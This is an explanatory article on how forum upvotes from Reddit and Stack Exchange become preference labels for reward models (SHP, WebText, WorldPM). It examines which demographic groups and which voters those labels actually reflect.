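# Whose preferences do upvote-based datasets encode?

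## How do upvotes become training labels?

Upvote-based datasets are collections of forum text that use forum users' votes in place of separate judgments of quality. Language model developers have used them since at least 2019. Most of the votes come from Reddit, which is made up of topic-specific forums called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, a site for programmers.

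Dataset builders use upvotes mainly because they cost little. Paying people to read two answers and pick the better one is slow and expensive, and forum users have already voted on millions of answers for free. But these users chose to visit the site, register and vote, rather than being drawn as a sample, and dataset builders then chose which votes to keep. Whose preferences end up in the data depends partly on the mechanics of voting and labelling.

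### Votes and scores

Registered Reddit users can upvote or downvote any post or comment once. Pew Research Center describes these votes as a way for users to indicate their opinion of what they have read. The score of a post or comment starts at 1 and equals its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit calls a user's accumulated score "karma", though its help text, as quoted by Android Authority, describes karma as only an approximate reflection of upvotes. Dataset builders use the term more loosely, for the score of a single post.

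Each vote records an opinion and also affects what later readers see. Reddit puts the highest-scoring comments at the top by default, as the journal explainer *What Is Reddit?* describes. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings.

Stack Exchange works in much the same way, except that the person who asked a question can also mark an answer as accepted. Its official guidance on voting is also narrower. In the help text for Stack Internal, a product it sells to organisations, the company asks users to upvote content that shows research effort and is useful and clear. Voters on the public sites may not follow that advice.

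### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to predict which response people would prefer. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs one number, the reward, instead of a next word.

The link between rewards and preferences is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, give the standard version. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for responses A and B, then

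P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = log(1 + e^(r(worse) − r(better))).

The loss falls as the reward for the response labeled "better" rises relative to the reward for the other response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a second model to write responses that receive high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from its initial version. They can also skip this training, sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward.

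The formula has no term for whose preference is being recorded, so each response gets a single reward for everybody. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists what developers combine in that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface the annotator used. With upvote-derived labels, the annotators are many strangers voting through Reddit's interface.

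### How SHP turns scores into labels

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to train reward models of this kind. Stanford's dataset card (2023) describes their procedure.

The dataset's builders began with 18 subreddits, each with at least 100,000 subscribers, where people ask questions and, they judged, value helpful answers. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so they started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time, which meant that votes influenced the collection before any comments were compared. They then used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit.

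The builders then kept only text posts from before 2023 that had no edits, no adult content and a score of at least 10. They dropped posts by moderators and deleted users. They compared only top-level comments (direct replies to the post) and took at most 50 per post. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, and its author could not be a moderator, a deleted user or the person who wrote the post.

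Scores in SHP equal 1 + upvotes − downvotes, so a post at the minimum score of 10 has nine more upvotes than downvotes, and a comment at the minimum score of 2 has one more. Every comment in SHP, including the less preferred one in each pair, therefore has more upvotes than downvotes.

The last step accounts for timing. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so a higher score alone is poor evidence of preference. The builders therefore keep a pair only when the later comment has the higher score, and infer that readers preferred it because it overtook the older one despite being visible for less time. They exclude pairs in which the older comment leads because its head start could explain the difference.

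Here is an invented example. Someone posts a question at 12:00 and the post reaches a score of 40. Two comments qualify:

| Comment | Posted | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12:10 | 11 | 0 | 1 + 11 − 0 = 12 |
| Y | 13:40 | 33 | 4 | 1 + 33 − 4 = 30 |

Y came 90 minutes after X and has the higher score, so the pair enters the dataset with Y as the preferred comment. The field seconds_difference records how many seconds after the losing comment the winner appeared, which is 5,400 here, and score_ratio is 30/12 = 2.5. The builders randomised which comment appears as "A" and which as "B". The label is 1 if Y is A and 0 if Y is B. If the two posting times were swapped and the votes stayed the same, the pair would not be in the dataset.

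One line in the card's list of selection criteria mistakenly requires the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other, the reverse of the rule above. The card's introduction and its definition of seconds_difference both make the preferred comment the later one, and *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) describes the dataset the same way. Published records match this. In one from a cooking subreddit, which also appears in the documentation of the successor dataset, *SHP-2*, the preferred comment has a score of 340 against 166 and a timestamp two seconds later.

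That record also shows a weakness in the rule. Two seconds of extra exposure cannot explain much of a score difference in either direction, so the label rests on the scores alone. Elapsed time is also only a rough proxy for views. A comment posted an hour late, just before a post becomes popular, may reach more readers than one that spent that hour on a quiet page. Barring a tie to the second, the earliest eligible comment under a post can never be labeled the preferred one, even if it is excellent and stays on top, because it is never the later comment in a pair.

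These rules produced 385,563 pairs, of which 348,718 are for training. In July 2023, Stanford NLP uploaded *SHP-2*, which is more than ten times larger, with 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites.

The label in both datasets is binary, so a pair scored 3 to 2 counts as much as one scored 340 to 166. The Stanford team suggest that users may want to keep only pairs with a large score ratio. In their test on the cooking subreddit, a model trained on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and on no more than five pairs per post, predicted the closer held-out pairs more accurately. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of vote margin on Stack Exchange by training separate models on pairs that differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more votes. They found no consistent effect, so it isn't clear that a wider margin makes a better label. The model trained on the narrowest margins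 scored lower on one benchmark (79.9% against 84–86%) and higher on another (75.2% against 71–74%).

### Other ways to use the same votes

The best-known early use of upvotes was to filter web pages, without comparing pairs. OpenAI wanted pages of decent quality for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, without paying anyone to read them. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they collected every outbound link on Reddit whose post had received at least 3 karma. Since a post starts at 1, that means at least two more upvotes than downvotes. The filter yielded 45 million links. After the team removed duplicates, Wikipedia pages and links created after December 2017, the dataset, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

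OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) treats a minimum score of 3 on a Reddit link as a sign that other users found it interesting, "whether educational or funny". Users voted on links, often to writing by someone other than the poster, and their votes determined whether GPT-2 would learn from the linked page. OpenAI never released the resulting dataset, WebText, but EleutherAI's public *OpenWebText2* uses the same minimum score and covers Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020.

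Two years after GPT-2, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used forum votes to give reward models a first round of training, before a second round on smaller sets of purpose-made comparisons. For Stack Exchange they computed each answer's score as

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest integer, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

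An answer with negative upvotes got a score of −1 instead. A plain count of upvotes cannot be negative, so "upvotes" here presumably means upvotes minus downvotes. The team then sampled pairs of answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, which gave 5.8 million training pairs.

The logarithm doesn't reduce the influence of very popular answers, because each label records only which of two answers scored higher. It does create ties. Every answer with between 11 and 21 upvotes rounds to 4, so two unaccepted answers in that range never form a pair. The logarithm also makes acceptance count for about as much as doubling the votes. Under this formula, an accepted answer with 11 upvotes beats an unaccepted one with 20, by 5 to 4. Wang and colleagues count acceptance as a single extra upvote, so under their rule the unaccepted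 answer wins, 20 to 12. Choosing between the rules means deciding how much the asker's judgment should count against other users' votes.

Askell and colleagues went further and turned each ranking into two statements, that the winner is good and that the loser is bad, because models pre-trained on this form usually adapted better to new tasks. An answer that a hundred people upvoted can therefore be labelled "bad" in training because another answer scored higher. For Reddit, they used 1.1 million pairs of comments from hand-picked subreddits and labelled the comment with more upvotes as better, without SHP's timing condition.

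These earlier uses date from 2019 (GPT-2), 2021 (the Askell experiments) and 2023 (Stanford's SHP and SHP-2 datasets, which anyone can still download). The clearest documented case from 2025 is WorldPM, by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Wang and colleagues first trained models on 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange. On a benchmark of human choices between chatbot answers, the Reddit-trained model picked the answer people preferred 55.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and the Stack Exchange model did so 62.8% of the time. The team then trained on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone. They report that scores on in-house evaluations rose by 4% to 8% when they added the resulting model to Qwen's internal RLHF pipeline.

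So a major developer was still turning upvotes into training labels in May 2025, though this doesn't establish what Qwen or anyone else trains on in 2026. The "World" in the project's name refers to a "unified representation of human preferences", but the people supplying those preferences are Stack Exchange voters.

### What the label leaves out

An SHP record contains the text of the post and of both comments, their timestamps and scores, and the label, but nothing about the voters. Some Stack Exchange records in *SHP-2* link to the profile of the person who wrote an answer, but they don't identify the people who upvoted it.

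A record also doesn't include how many people saw a comment. In the invented example, 37 people voted on Y. They could be a fifth of its readers or one in a thousand, and the readers who didn't vote may also have had opinions about it.

Scores also don't show how divided the voters were. A comment with 19 upvotes and no downvotes has a Reddit score of 20, and so does a comment with 119 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Reddit used to display separate totals, which its administrators deliberately distorted as a defence against spam. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* reports that the administrators replaced them with a single "% like it" figure. SHP includes that percentage for posts but not for comments, which carry the labels, so it can't be used to tell whether voters agreed about a comment. In the example, Y wins even though four people disliked it and everyone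 who voted on X approved of it.

Finally, the label doesn't record why people voted. The Stanford team intends it to reflect helpfulness but warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. The team adds that scores are public and influence later votes, so the label might have been different if people had voted independently.

Of these gaps, the missing voters matter most for the question of whose preferences the data encode. A chain of selection lies between the general public and a finished label:

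1. the general population;
2. the people who visit the site;
3. the visitors who hold an account;
4. the account holders who vote;
5. the communities that the dataset builder samples;
6. the comments that survive moderation and the builder's filters, and so are there to win or lose.

Modest differences between groups compound over the three steps from population to voters. Suppose two groups are equally large in the population, and members of the first are 1.5 times as likely as members of the second to pass each step. The first group then supplies 1.5³, or about 3.4, voters for every one from the second, which is 77% of the total. The choice of communities can widen or narrow that gap, and the removal of comments changes what the remaining voters can vote on.

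## Who uses Reddit and Stack Exchange?

The first selection happens before anyone votes, because only some people visit the site. It produces a skew, which is a difference in make-up between the voters and a stated reference population. The choice of reference population matters because Reddit's users could resemble American adults in some respect and still differ greatly from the world's population.

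Stanford researchers warn on SHP's dataset card that Reddit users are "disproportionately male and from developed, Western, and English-speaking countries". They attribute this to Pew Research Center without naming a report. People who repeat the claim often add "young", which isn't on the card, though Pew's data supported it at the time. The part about countries is harder to trace to Pew, because its surveys of Reddit use cover only adults in the United States.

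### The 2016 figures

AI researchers mostly know Reddit's demographics from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of ever-larger language models. The paper argued that a very large dataset is not necessarily diverse. One of its examples was GPT-2, whose training pages came from links on Reddit. It cited a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29.

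The chapter Bender and colleagues cite, in Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site*, is mainly about people who get news on Reddit. Of that group, 71% were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. They made up 2% of US adults, while all Reddit users made up 4%. Bender and colleagues don't seem to have confused the two groups. TechJunkie, a consumer technology site, reports Pew's figures for all US Reddit users as 67% men and 64% aged 18 to 29, and lists the 71% for news users separately. TechJunkie is a weak source, but its numbers here agree with both Bender and colleagues and Pew's text.

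Among all US adults at the time, 49% were men and 22% were under 30. Reddit's users were also more likely to call themselves liberal (43%, compared with 24% of all adults). The racial differences were smaller, with White adults making up 70% of users and 65% of the population, and Black adults making up 7% of users and 12% of the population.

It is safe to infer from the Pew Research Center survey that a large majority of Reddit users were men, but not exactly how large. Pew surveyed 4,654 people in January and February 2016, and 4% of them is fewer than 200 Reddit users. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points around a figure like 67%, and weighting usually widens it. Fortune (2016) covered the first edition of the report in February, and wrote that about 7% of adult internet users used Reddit, and that roughly 70% of those Reddit users were men and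 56% were aged 18 to 29. In May, Pew reissued the report with new weights and put Reddit use at 4% of all adults. Most adults were online by then, so the different base explains little of the drop.

Other early Pew Research Center surveys also found that men were more likely than women to use Reddit. In 2013, Pew interviewed 2,252 adults by telephone in its first survey of Reddit as a separate platform. Among internet users aged 18 to 29, 15% of men used Reddit, compared with 5% of women. Axios (2018) reported from another Pew survey that Reddit had by far the highest ratio of male to female users of any site compared.

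### American users in 2026

Pew asked again between January 30 and June 18, 2026. This time it drew a sample of postal addresses and reached 5,511 adults. According to Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology Summary* (2026), 2,473 of them answered online, 2,694 on paper and 344 by phone. A quarter of them use Reddit. The results by group, from Pew Research Center's fact sheet, are:

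| US adults | Share who ever use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Men; women | 27%; 23% |
| Ages 18–29; 30–49; 50–64; 65 and over | 40%; 35%; 18%; 6% |
| High school or less; some college; college graduate | 12%; 27%; 36% |
| Income under $30,000; $30,000–69,999; $70,000–99,999; $100,000 or more | 16%; 20%; 27%; 36% |
| White; Hispanic; Black; Asian | 25%; 19%; 26%; 43% |
| Urban; suburban; rural | 27%; 29%; 16% |
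| Republican; Democratic (including people who lean to either party) | 20%; 32% |

These are usage rates, the share of each group that uses Reddit. The figures from 2016 are audience shares, the share of Reddit's users that belongs to each group, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. To convert a usage rate, multiply it by the group's share of the population and divide by the same product summed over all groups:

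audience share of group g = (population share of g × usage rate of g) / (sum of population share × usage rate over all groups).

If the population has equal numbers of men and women, men make up 27 / (27 + 23) = 54% of the audience. If men are 49% of adults, as in Pew's 2016 comparison, they make up 53%. Both figures are far below 67%.

If 4% of adults used Reddit in 2016 and 67% of those users were men, the same formula in reverse gives usage rates of about 5.5% for men and 2.6% for women. Usage has since grown roughly fivefold among men and ninefold among women. American men were about twice as likely as women to use Reddit in 2016 and are now about 1.2 times as likely. The remaining four-point gap is only a little larger than its sampling error, which is around three points if the survey's overall margin of 1.8 points accounts for the precision lost to weighting.

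For age, the conversion needs the age mix of the population. TechJunkie gives Pew's 2016 mix, which is slightly out of date but close enough for a rough estimate:

| Age | Share of US adults, 2016 | Share of US Reddit users, 2016 | Estimated share of US Reddit users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 22% | 64% | 33% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 29% | 45% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 6% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 1% | 4% |

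Adults under 30 have gone from nearly two-thirds of Reddit's American users to about one-third, so most of these users in 2026 are 30 or older. The largest group is now between 30 and 49. The true share under 30 is probably a little below 33%, because the country has aged since 2016. Reddit's users are still younger than the population, and an adult under 30 is almost seven times as likely to use the site as one over 65.

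Stanford's card omits some larger differences. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who stopped at high school, and Democrats are 1.6 times as likely as Republicans. If the population had equal numbers of each party's supporters, 62% of those on Reddit would be Democrats. A description of Reddit's American users today would do better to mention education, age and politics before gender.

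Multiplying these ratios together would be a mistake, because the groups overlap. Graduates earn more on average, so some of the income gap probably reflects the education gap. Pew's fact sheet breaks usage down by one trait at a time, so it doesn't show how many users are, say, young male graduates.

### Other surveys, other totals

The growth from 4% to 25% reflects both real change and changes in method. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report that usage rose from 18% in 2021 to 26% in 2025, but caution that Pew switched from phone interviews to web and paper questionnaires in 2023 and later added phone interviews back. The 2016 survey used a standing panel whose members mostly answered online. The panel's cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined to join or dropped out, was 2.9%, compared with 29% for the address-based survey in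 2025. A low response rate doesn't prove that a sample is biased, but it leaves more for weighting to correct.

Survey figures for single age groups also vary from year to year. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) drew on the 2025 survey, in which roughly half of adults under 30 used Reddit. In 2026, 40% did. Young people may be leaving, but the overall rate barely changed and under-30s are a small part of the sample, so one year's result isn't enough to tell.

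Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* puts usage at 45% of US adults in the summer of 2025, while Pew's estimate was 26%. Both asked whether people ever use the site. Verasight recruits its panel partly through online targeting, which may find people who spend more time online, whereas Pew mails its invitations and sends a paper questionnaire to those who don't reply. If the overall rate can differ this much, the make-up of the users might differ too, but Verasight's headline result doesn't break users down by group.

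Web traffic measurements show an even larger audience, and an older one. EMARKETER's *Reddit has outgrown its young stereotype* cites the audience-measurement company Comscore, which counted 124.5 million unique US visitors in March 2026, 62% of them aged 35 or over. Pew's 25% amounts to between 65 and 70 million adults. Part of the difference is probably people who reach a Reddit page from a search engine and wouldn't tell a pollster that they use Reddit. Comscore's count is the broadest, but it is the least useful for interpreting upvotes because many of these visitors have no account and can't vote.

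### Visiting and staying

Pew asks people whether they ever use a site, so it counts someone who opens Reddit once a month the same as someone who reads it for two hours a day, although the second person has many more opportunities to vote.

Men and women can be about equally likely to use a platform even when men use it more often. In Pew's 2026 survey, 85% of men and 83% of women used YouTube, but in a separate survey in early 2025, Gottfried and Park found that 58% of men and 39% of women visited it every day. The 2025 survey asked about daily use of four platforms, and Reddit wasn't one of them. Reddit's American audience may therefore be 54% male by reach and considerably more male by time spent, but Pew's data can't confirm this.

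The same distinction may explain conflicting descriptions of Reddit's audience in Britain. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, described the site as male-skewed in 2024, and Reddit has since claimed a gender-balanced audience there. Reddit sells advertising, so it benefits from appearing to reach everybody, but the two descriptions could both be correct. More women may have joined in the meantime, or equal numbers of men and women may visit for unequal lengths of time. Suppose a million men average 30 minutes a day on the site and a million women average 15. The audience would be gender-balanced, but men would account for two-thirds of the time spent there, and for about two-thirds of the votes if votes roughly follow reading time.

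### Country and language

Pew surveys only Americans, so the evidence for "Western and English-speaking" has to come mainly from Reddit. According to a company statement relayed by TechJunkie, 54% of Reddit's audience was in the United States in January 2017. By 2026 Reddit had 130.3 million daily users, of whom 50.7 million (39%) were in the United States. The two percentages may be based on different ways of counting users, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

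The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so at either date Americans' share of Reddit's users was at least nine times their share of the world's population. The card's claim about countries is therefore clearly true if the comparison is with the world's population, but it doesn't follow from Pew's research. A figure for daily users outside the United States also counts Canadians and Indians together, so it is weak evidence of how Western or English-speaking the rest of the audience is.

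Online totals of Reddit users by country can be misleading. TechJunkie repeats a figure from the data company Statista of 222 million American users in 2020. That would be about two-thirds of the entire US population, but Pew found that only 18% of adults used Reddit early the next year. The figure presumably counts visits, devices or something else other than people.

Machine translation has since made a comment's language a less reliable guide to who reads it. Reddit told investors in its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it offered translation in 30 languages, and called this "a major driver of top-of-funnel growth outside the U.S." "Top-of-funnel" refers to first-time visitors who have not yet registered or formed a habit. Reddit also described an effort to find the most popular interests in each country and build content, partnerships and marketing around them. It began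 in India and was extending the effort to Australia, Brazil, Germany and France.

A reader in São Paulo can now follow an English discussion in Portuguese. If she registers and upvotes a comment, her vote should count towards the same score as one from Ohio, and an SHP-style record would not show which vote was which. Because she is voting on a translation, she might reward an explanation that is clear in Portuguese but muddled in English, or downvote a joke that the translation ruined. How often this happens is unknown, since the company's remark was about arrivals, not votes. But a dataset of English comments from 2026 could include the preferences of people who don't read English, which was much less likely when Stanford built SHP.

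### Stack Exchange

Less data is available on Stack Exchange users, and most of it covers Stack Overflow. The company's annual developer survey last included a question about gender in 2022. Of the more than 70,000 people who took part that year, about 92% were men and 5% were women.

Just under a fifth of the respondents lived in the United States and a little under a tenth in India, with Germany and Britain next. They are more international than Reddit's audience, even by Reddit's 2026 figures. They still use English, which the main Stack Overflow site requires for posts. The company runs separate versions in Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Japanese. Many respondents presumably speak another language at home and use English for work, so "English-speaking" means something different for them than for users of a mostly American forum.

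Stack Overflow recruits many respondents through its own site and mailing lists. They choose to take part, so the survey isn't a random sample and has no meaningful margin of error. It may overrepresent people who feel they belong on the site, which could raise the male share. But the bias would have to be very large to change the basic result. Even if the true male share were 80%, Stack Overflow would still be more male than Reddit was in any of the Pew surveys above.

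Stack Exchange also hosts communities on subjects other than programming, such as cooking and philosophy, and the developer survey was not meant to describe their users. Applying its 92% figure to every Stack Exchange label would be a guess, though the more technical sites seem likely to have mostly male audiences.

### A vote keeps its date

None of the 2026 figures describe the people whose votes are in SHP. Its posts all date from before 2023, and Stanford last updated the dataset card in early 2023, so the scores can't include later votes, and the labels won't change if Reddit's audience becomes more balanced.

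Each dataset therefore needs demographic data from its own years. GPT-2's links end in December 2017, and Pew's 2016 survey roughly fits the later ones, so Bender and colleagues had good reason to cite it alongside GPT-2. *OpenWebText2* runs to April 2020, so it covers both the young male audience found in Pew's first survey in 2013 and several years of later growth.

It is harder to tell which years' users SHP reflects. The dataset was built starting from each subreddit's top posts, and posts tend to score higher when more people are there to vote. Reddit's reach among American adults rose from 11% in 2019 to 18% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, though the survey method changed during that period. SHP therefore probably leans towards the later years of its range, when the audience was larger and, if the change since 2016 was gradual, somewhat less male. The search for similar posts would have added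 some from years with fewer users.

Anyone with the dataset can use the comments' timestamps to count the pairs from each year, then weight the surveys accordingly. This would give a better estimate of the American part of the audience than any single survey does. If, for example, 30% of the pairs came from years when men were 67% of US users and 70% from years when they were 60%, the weighted figure would be 0.3 × 67 + 0.7 × 60, or about 62%. Foreign users would need a separate estimate, which Pew can't supply.

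The date matters more for age than for gender. Applying the 2016 figures to comments from 2026 would overstate the share of the American audience under 30 by about 30 percentage points and the male share by about 13.

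## Which users actually vote?

Surveys and traffic counts describe the people who read Reddit and Stack Exchange. Anyone can read these sites, but they count votes from only some users. Someone who reads Reddit every day without an account has no effect on its scores, and neither does an account holder who never votes. Voters might resemble the wider audience or differ from it a great deal, and audience figures alone don't show which.

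### Reddit readers without accounts

Reddit (2025) reported logged-in and logged-out daily users separately in its results for the third quarter of 2025. It defines a daily user as anyone with a unique identifier who visits a Reddit page or opens the app at least once in 24 hours.

| Daily users, July–September 2025 | Logged in | Logged out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1 million | 28.5 million | 51.6 million |
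| Other countries | 27.1 million | 37.3 million | 64.4 million |
| World | 50.2 million | 65.8 million | 116.0 million |

On an average day, 57% of Reddit's users were logged out and couldn't vote. This figure only approximates the share of people without accounts. An account holder who follows a search result without logging in counts as logged out. Reddit also counts identifiers rather than people, so someone who uses a logged-in laptop and a logged-out phone probably counts twice.

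Most visitors also come rarely. Reddit had 443.8 million weekly users in the same quarter, so the average weekly user visited on about 1.8 days out of seven (116.0 × 7 / 443.8). Only logged-in users can vote, and they probably visit more often than that, which would give them more chances to do so.

Requiring users to log in before they vote changes the national mix only slightly. Americans were 46% of logged-in users and 43% of logged-out users. But most of Reddit's recent growth outside the United States came from logged-out users, who can't vote. They accounted for 11.0 million of the 15.4 million daily users Reddit added there in a year. The readers whom machine translation brings in may therefore take some time to affect scores, if they ever do.

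More recent figures for the United States look similar. *Reddit Earns More From Fewer U.S. Users* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that over the following year, logged-in American users rose by 1% and logged-out users fell by 4%. Applying these changes to the 2025 figures gives about 23.3 million logged-in and 27.4 million logged-out users, which matches the total of 50.7 million American daily users that Reddit reported for the third quarter of 2026. About 46% of these daily users could vote without first logging in.

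That share may soon rise. Reddit plans to test a primarily logged-in version of the site in selected markets outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). The German article *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* (2026) adds that the company wants most of its content to require a login. According to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Drops As Soft Q4 Revenue Guidance, Search Traffic Decline*, chief executive Steve Huffman's reasons are better ad targeting, more engagement and protection of Reddit's data, which the company licenses to Google and OpenAI for uses including model training.

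Reddit announced the plan on October 29, 2026, and warned that search engines were sending it fewer visitors. It said its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if the decline continued. Most of the lost visitors are logged out, so Reddit's audience could shrink by millions while its number of voters stayed almost the same. A login requirement might add voters, because some people who register to keep reading will presumably start to vote. Either change would alter the relation between Reddit's audience and its voters, so an adjustment calculated for 2025 might not suit votes cast in 2027.

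### Earning a vote on Stack Exchange

To vote on Stack Exchange, users need reputation, a points total that depends mostly on other people's votes on their posts. Most sites in the network have long required 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote. Stack Exchange records vote clicks from users with fewer than 15 points, but those clicks don't change the displayed score. Someone who asks a question can accept an answer to it at any reputation, so acceptance is sometimes the only say a newcomer has.

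New users start with 1 point, and each upvote on an answer brings 10. Two such upvotes are enough to begin upvoting, and 13 are enough to begin downvoting. These thresholds are low for anyone who writes answers, but many people use the site for years without posting anything, so they may never affect a score.

The rule also requires newcomers to write something that existing voters approve of before they can vote, so those who share the site's expectations about a good post should qualify sooner. Reddit has no similar site-wide filter.

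Each Stack Exchange site tracks reputation separately, but a user with 200 points on one site receives a 100-point bonus on any other they join, which is enough to upvote there immediately. A programmer with an established Stack Overflow account can therefore upvote on the cooking site without ever having posted there. *SHP-2* draws on 59 Stack Exchange sites, so some of the votes on its non-technical sites could come from the network's large population of programmers, though the share is unknown.

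The reputation rule may widen the gender gap. In *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2019), Anna May, Johannes Wachs and Anikó Hannák found that the average woman on the site had roughly half the reputation of the average man. Men wrote more answers and earned more reputation for each one, while women asked more questions. Until November 2019, an upvote on a question brought 5 points, so someone who only asked questions needed 25 upvotes to gain the right to downvote, while someone who only answered needed 13.

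The finding makes it likely that women were more often below the reputation thresholds for voting, especially the one for downvoting, but it doesn't show that half as many women as men could vote. A few users with enormous reputations pull up an average, and a person with 100,000 points gets one vote on each post, just like a person with 200. Men were already about 92% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey, so their share of voters could not have been much higher.

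### How often account holders vote

Reddit's public data include vote totals for posts and comments but don't link votes to users. To see who votes and how often, researchers need volunteers who share their activity.

*Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) followed 309 registered Reddit users from August 2015 to July 2016. The volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded every click, page load and vote they made on Reddit while logged in, about 1.8 million interactions in total.

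About half of the volunteers voted in less than 1% of their interactions. The average volunteer had about 5,800 interactions over the year, so 1% would be 58 votes, or roughly one a week. A few very active people raise this average, so the typical volunteer probably had fewer interactions.

People who used Reddit more cast more votes in total, but votes made up just a slightly larger share of their interactions. A user's total activity explained only about 4% of the variation in that share. So two people who spend equal time on the site can differ widely in how much they affect its scores.

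The volunteers also cast 73% of their votes (30,421 of 41,540 posts) without first viewing the post's content or comments. Nearly a third of voters viewed either one less than 20% of the time, while 17% did so at least 80% of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to vote without viewing either.

This weakens the reasoning behind OpenAI's WebText, whose builders treated a score of 3 on a Reddit link as a sign that people had found the linked page interesting. If three-quarters of the votes came from people who hadn't opened the page through Reddit, the score measured the headline's appeal at least as much as the page's. Some of these voters may have seen the article elsewhere, though, and the title of a joke or a question may contain everything there is to judge.

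The 73% figure matters less for comment labels such as SHP's, because Reddit normally shows a comment's text next to its voting arrows. Comments also received about four and a half times as many votes as posts. A person can still upvote a comment after reading only its first line, and click records don't show when this happens.

The researchers recruited volunteers through posts in several subreddits, so participants had to see a post, choose to respond and accept a year of monitoring. That probably favours regular visitors and people less worried about privacy. If so, the ordinary account holder may have voted even less than the volunteers did. Glenski and colleagues don't present the group as representative, and they draw conclusions only about how users browse and vote, not what they vote on. The extension also ran only in Firefox and Chrome and missed private browsing. The data are now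 ten years old, and people may vote differently in a phone app.

### A small group casts most of the votes

A larger set of votes comes from Reddit users who chose to make their voting history public through a setting on their profile page. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used part of a collection of these histories to train a system that predicts individual users' votes. The sample contained 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts in 18 subreddits, and 74% of the votes were upvotes.

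The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. On average, each cast about 55 times as many votes as a user in the remaining 90%. A score may seem to come from a broad public when most of its points come from a small number of habitual voters, many of whom also voted on the other posts in the same subreddit.

Two features of the sample bias the estimate in opposite directions. The sample contains only people who voted at least once. If it included account holders who never voted, the most active tenth would account for an even larger share of the votes. The sample also covers only 18 subreddits, none of them about gardening, so someone who votes constantly in a gardening subreddit and once in r/politics looks like an occasional voter. Counting people's votes across all of Reddit might show less concentration.

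r/politics supplied 1,082,006 of the votes, or 55%, and political discussion may attract unusually persistent voters. All the votes are on posts, so the 86% may not hold for comments, which are what SHP compares.

These users selected themselves differently from the browser volunteers. They had to find the setting, which Reddit's newer design makes less prominent, and decide they didn't mind strangers seeing what they had upvoted. People who vote on embarrassing or sensitive posts had good reason to leave it off. The headlines quoted in the paper are about the Hong Kong protests, Donald Trump's first impeachment and the start of the coronavirus pandemic, so many of the votes date from late 2019 and early 2020. Those dates fall within the period SHP covers and at the very end of the period *OpenWebText2* covers.

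The two samples, taken four years apart with different methods, show that most account holders vote little and a minority votes a lot, though neither can give a precise figure for Reddit as a whole. Similar imbalances are common wherever people contribute voluntarily, so Reddit's comment votes are unlikely to be spread evenly.

### From accounts to votes

Unequal voting biases the labels only if frequent voters differ from other people. The formula that converts usage rates into audience shares can also estimate a group's share of the votes. The group's share of account holders replaces its share of the population, and its average number of votes per account holder replaces its usage rate.

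Suppose women are 46% of account holders. This is what Pew's 2026 usage rates imply for Reddit's American audience, if account holders have the same make-up as the audience. Suppose also that women vote half as often as men. Their share of the votes is then

(0.46 × 0.5) / (0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 1) = 0.23 / 0.77, or about 30%.

If women voted half as often as men, a nearly balanced audience would produce votes that were 70% male, a higher share than men made up in Pew's 2016 survey of Reddit users. That voting rate is hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on it. If women voted 80% as often as men, they would cast 41% of the votes, and if they voted 20% more often than men, they would cast a slight majority.

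Concentration can produce a similar result without a large difference between most men and most women. Take voters who are 54% male, and suppose that men make up 70% of the most active tenth. The other nine-tenths must then be about 52% male, close to even. With the active tenth casting 86% of the votes, as in the *Cura* sample, men's share of all votes is

0.86 × 70% + 0.14 × 52% = 67.5%.

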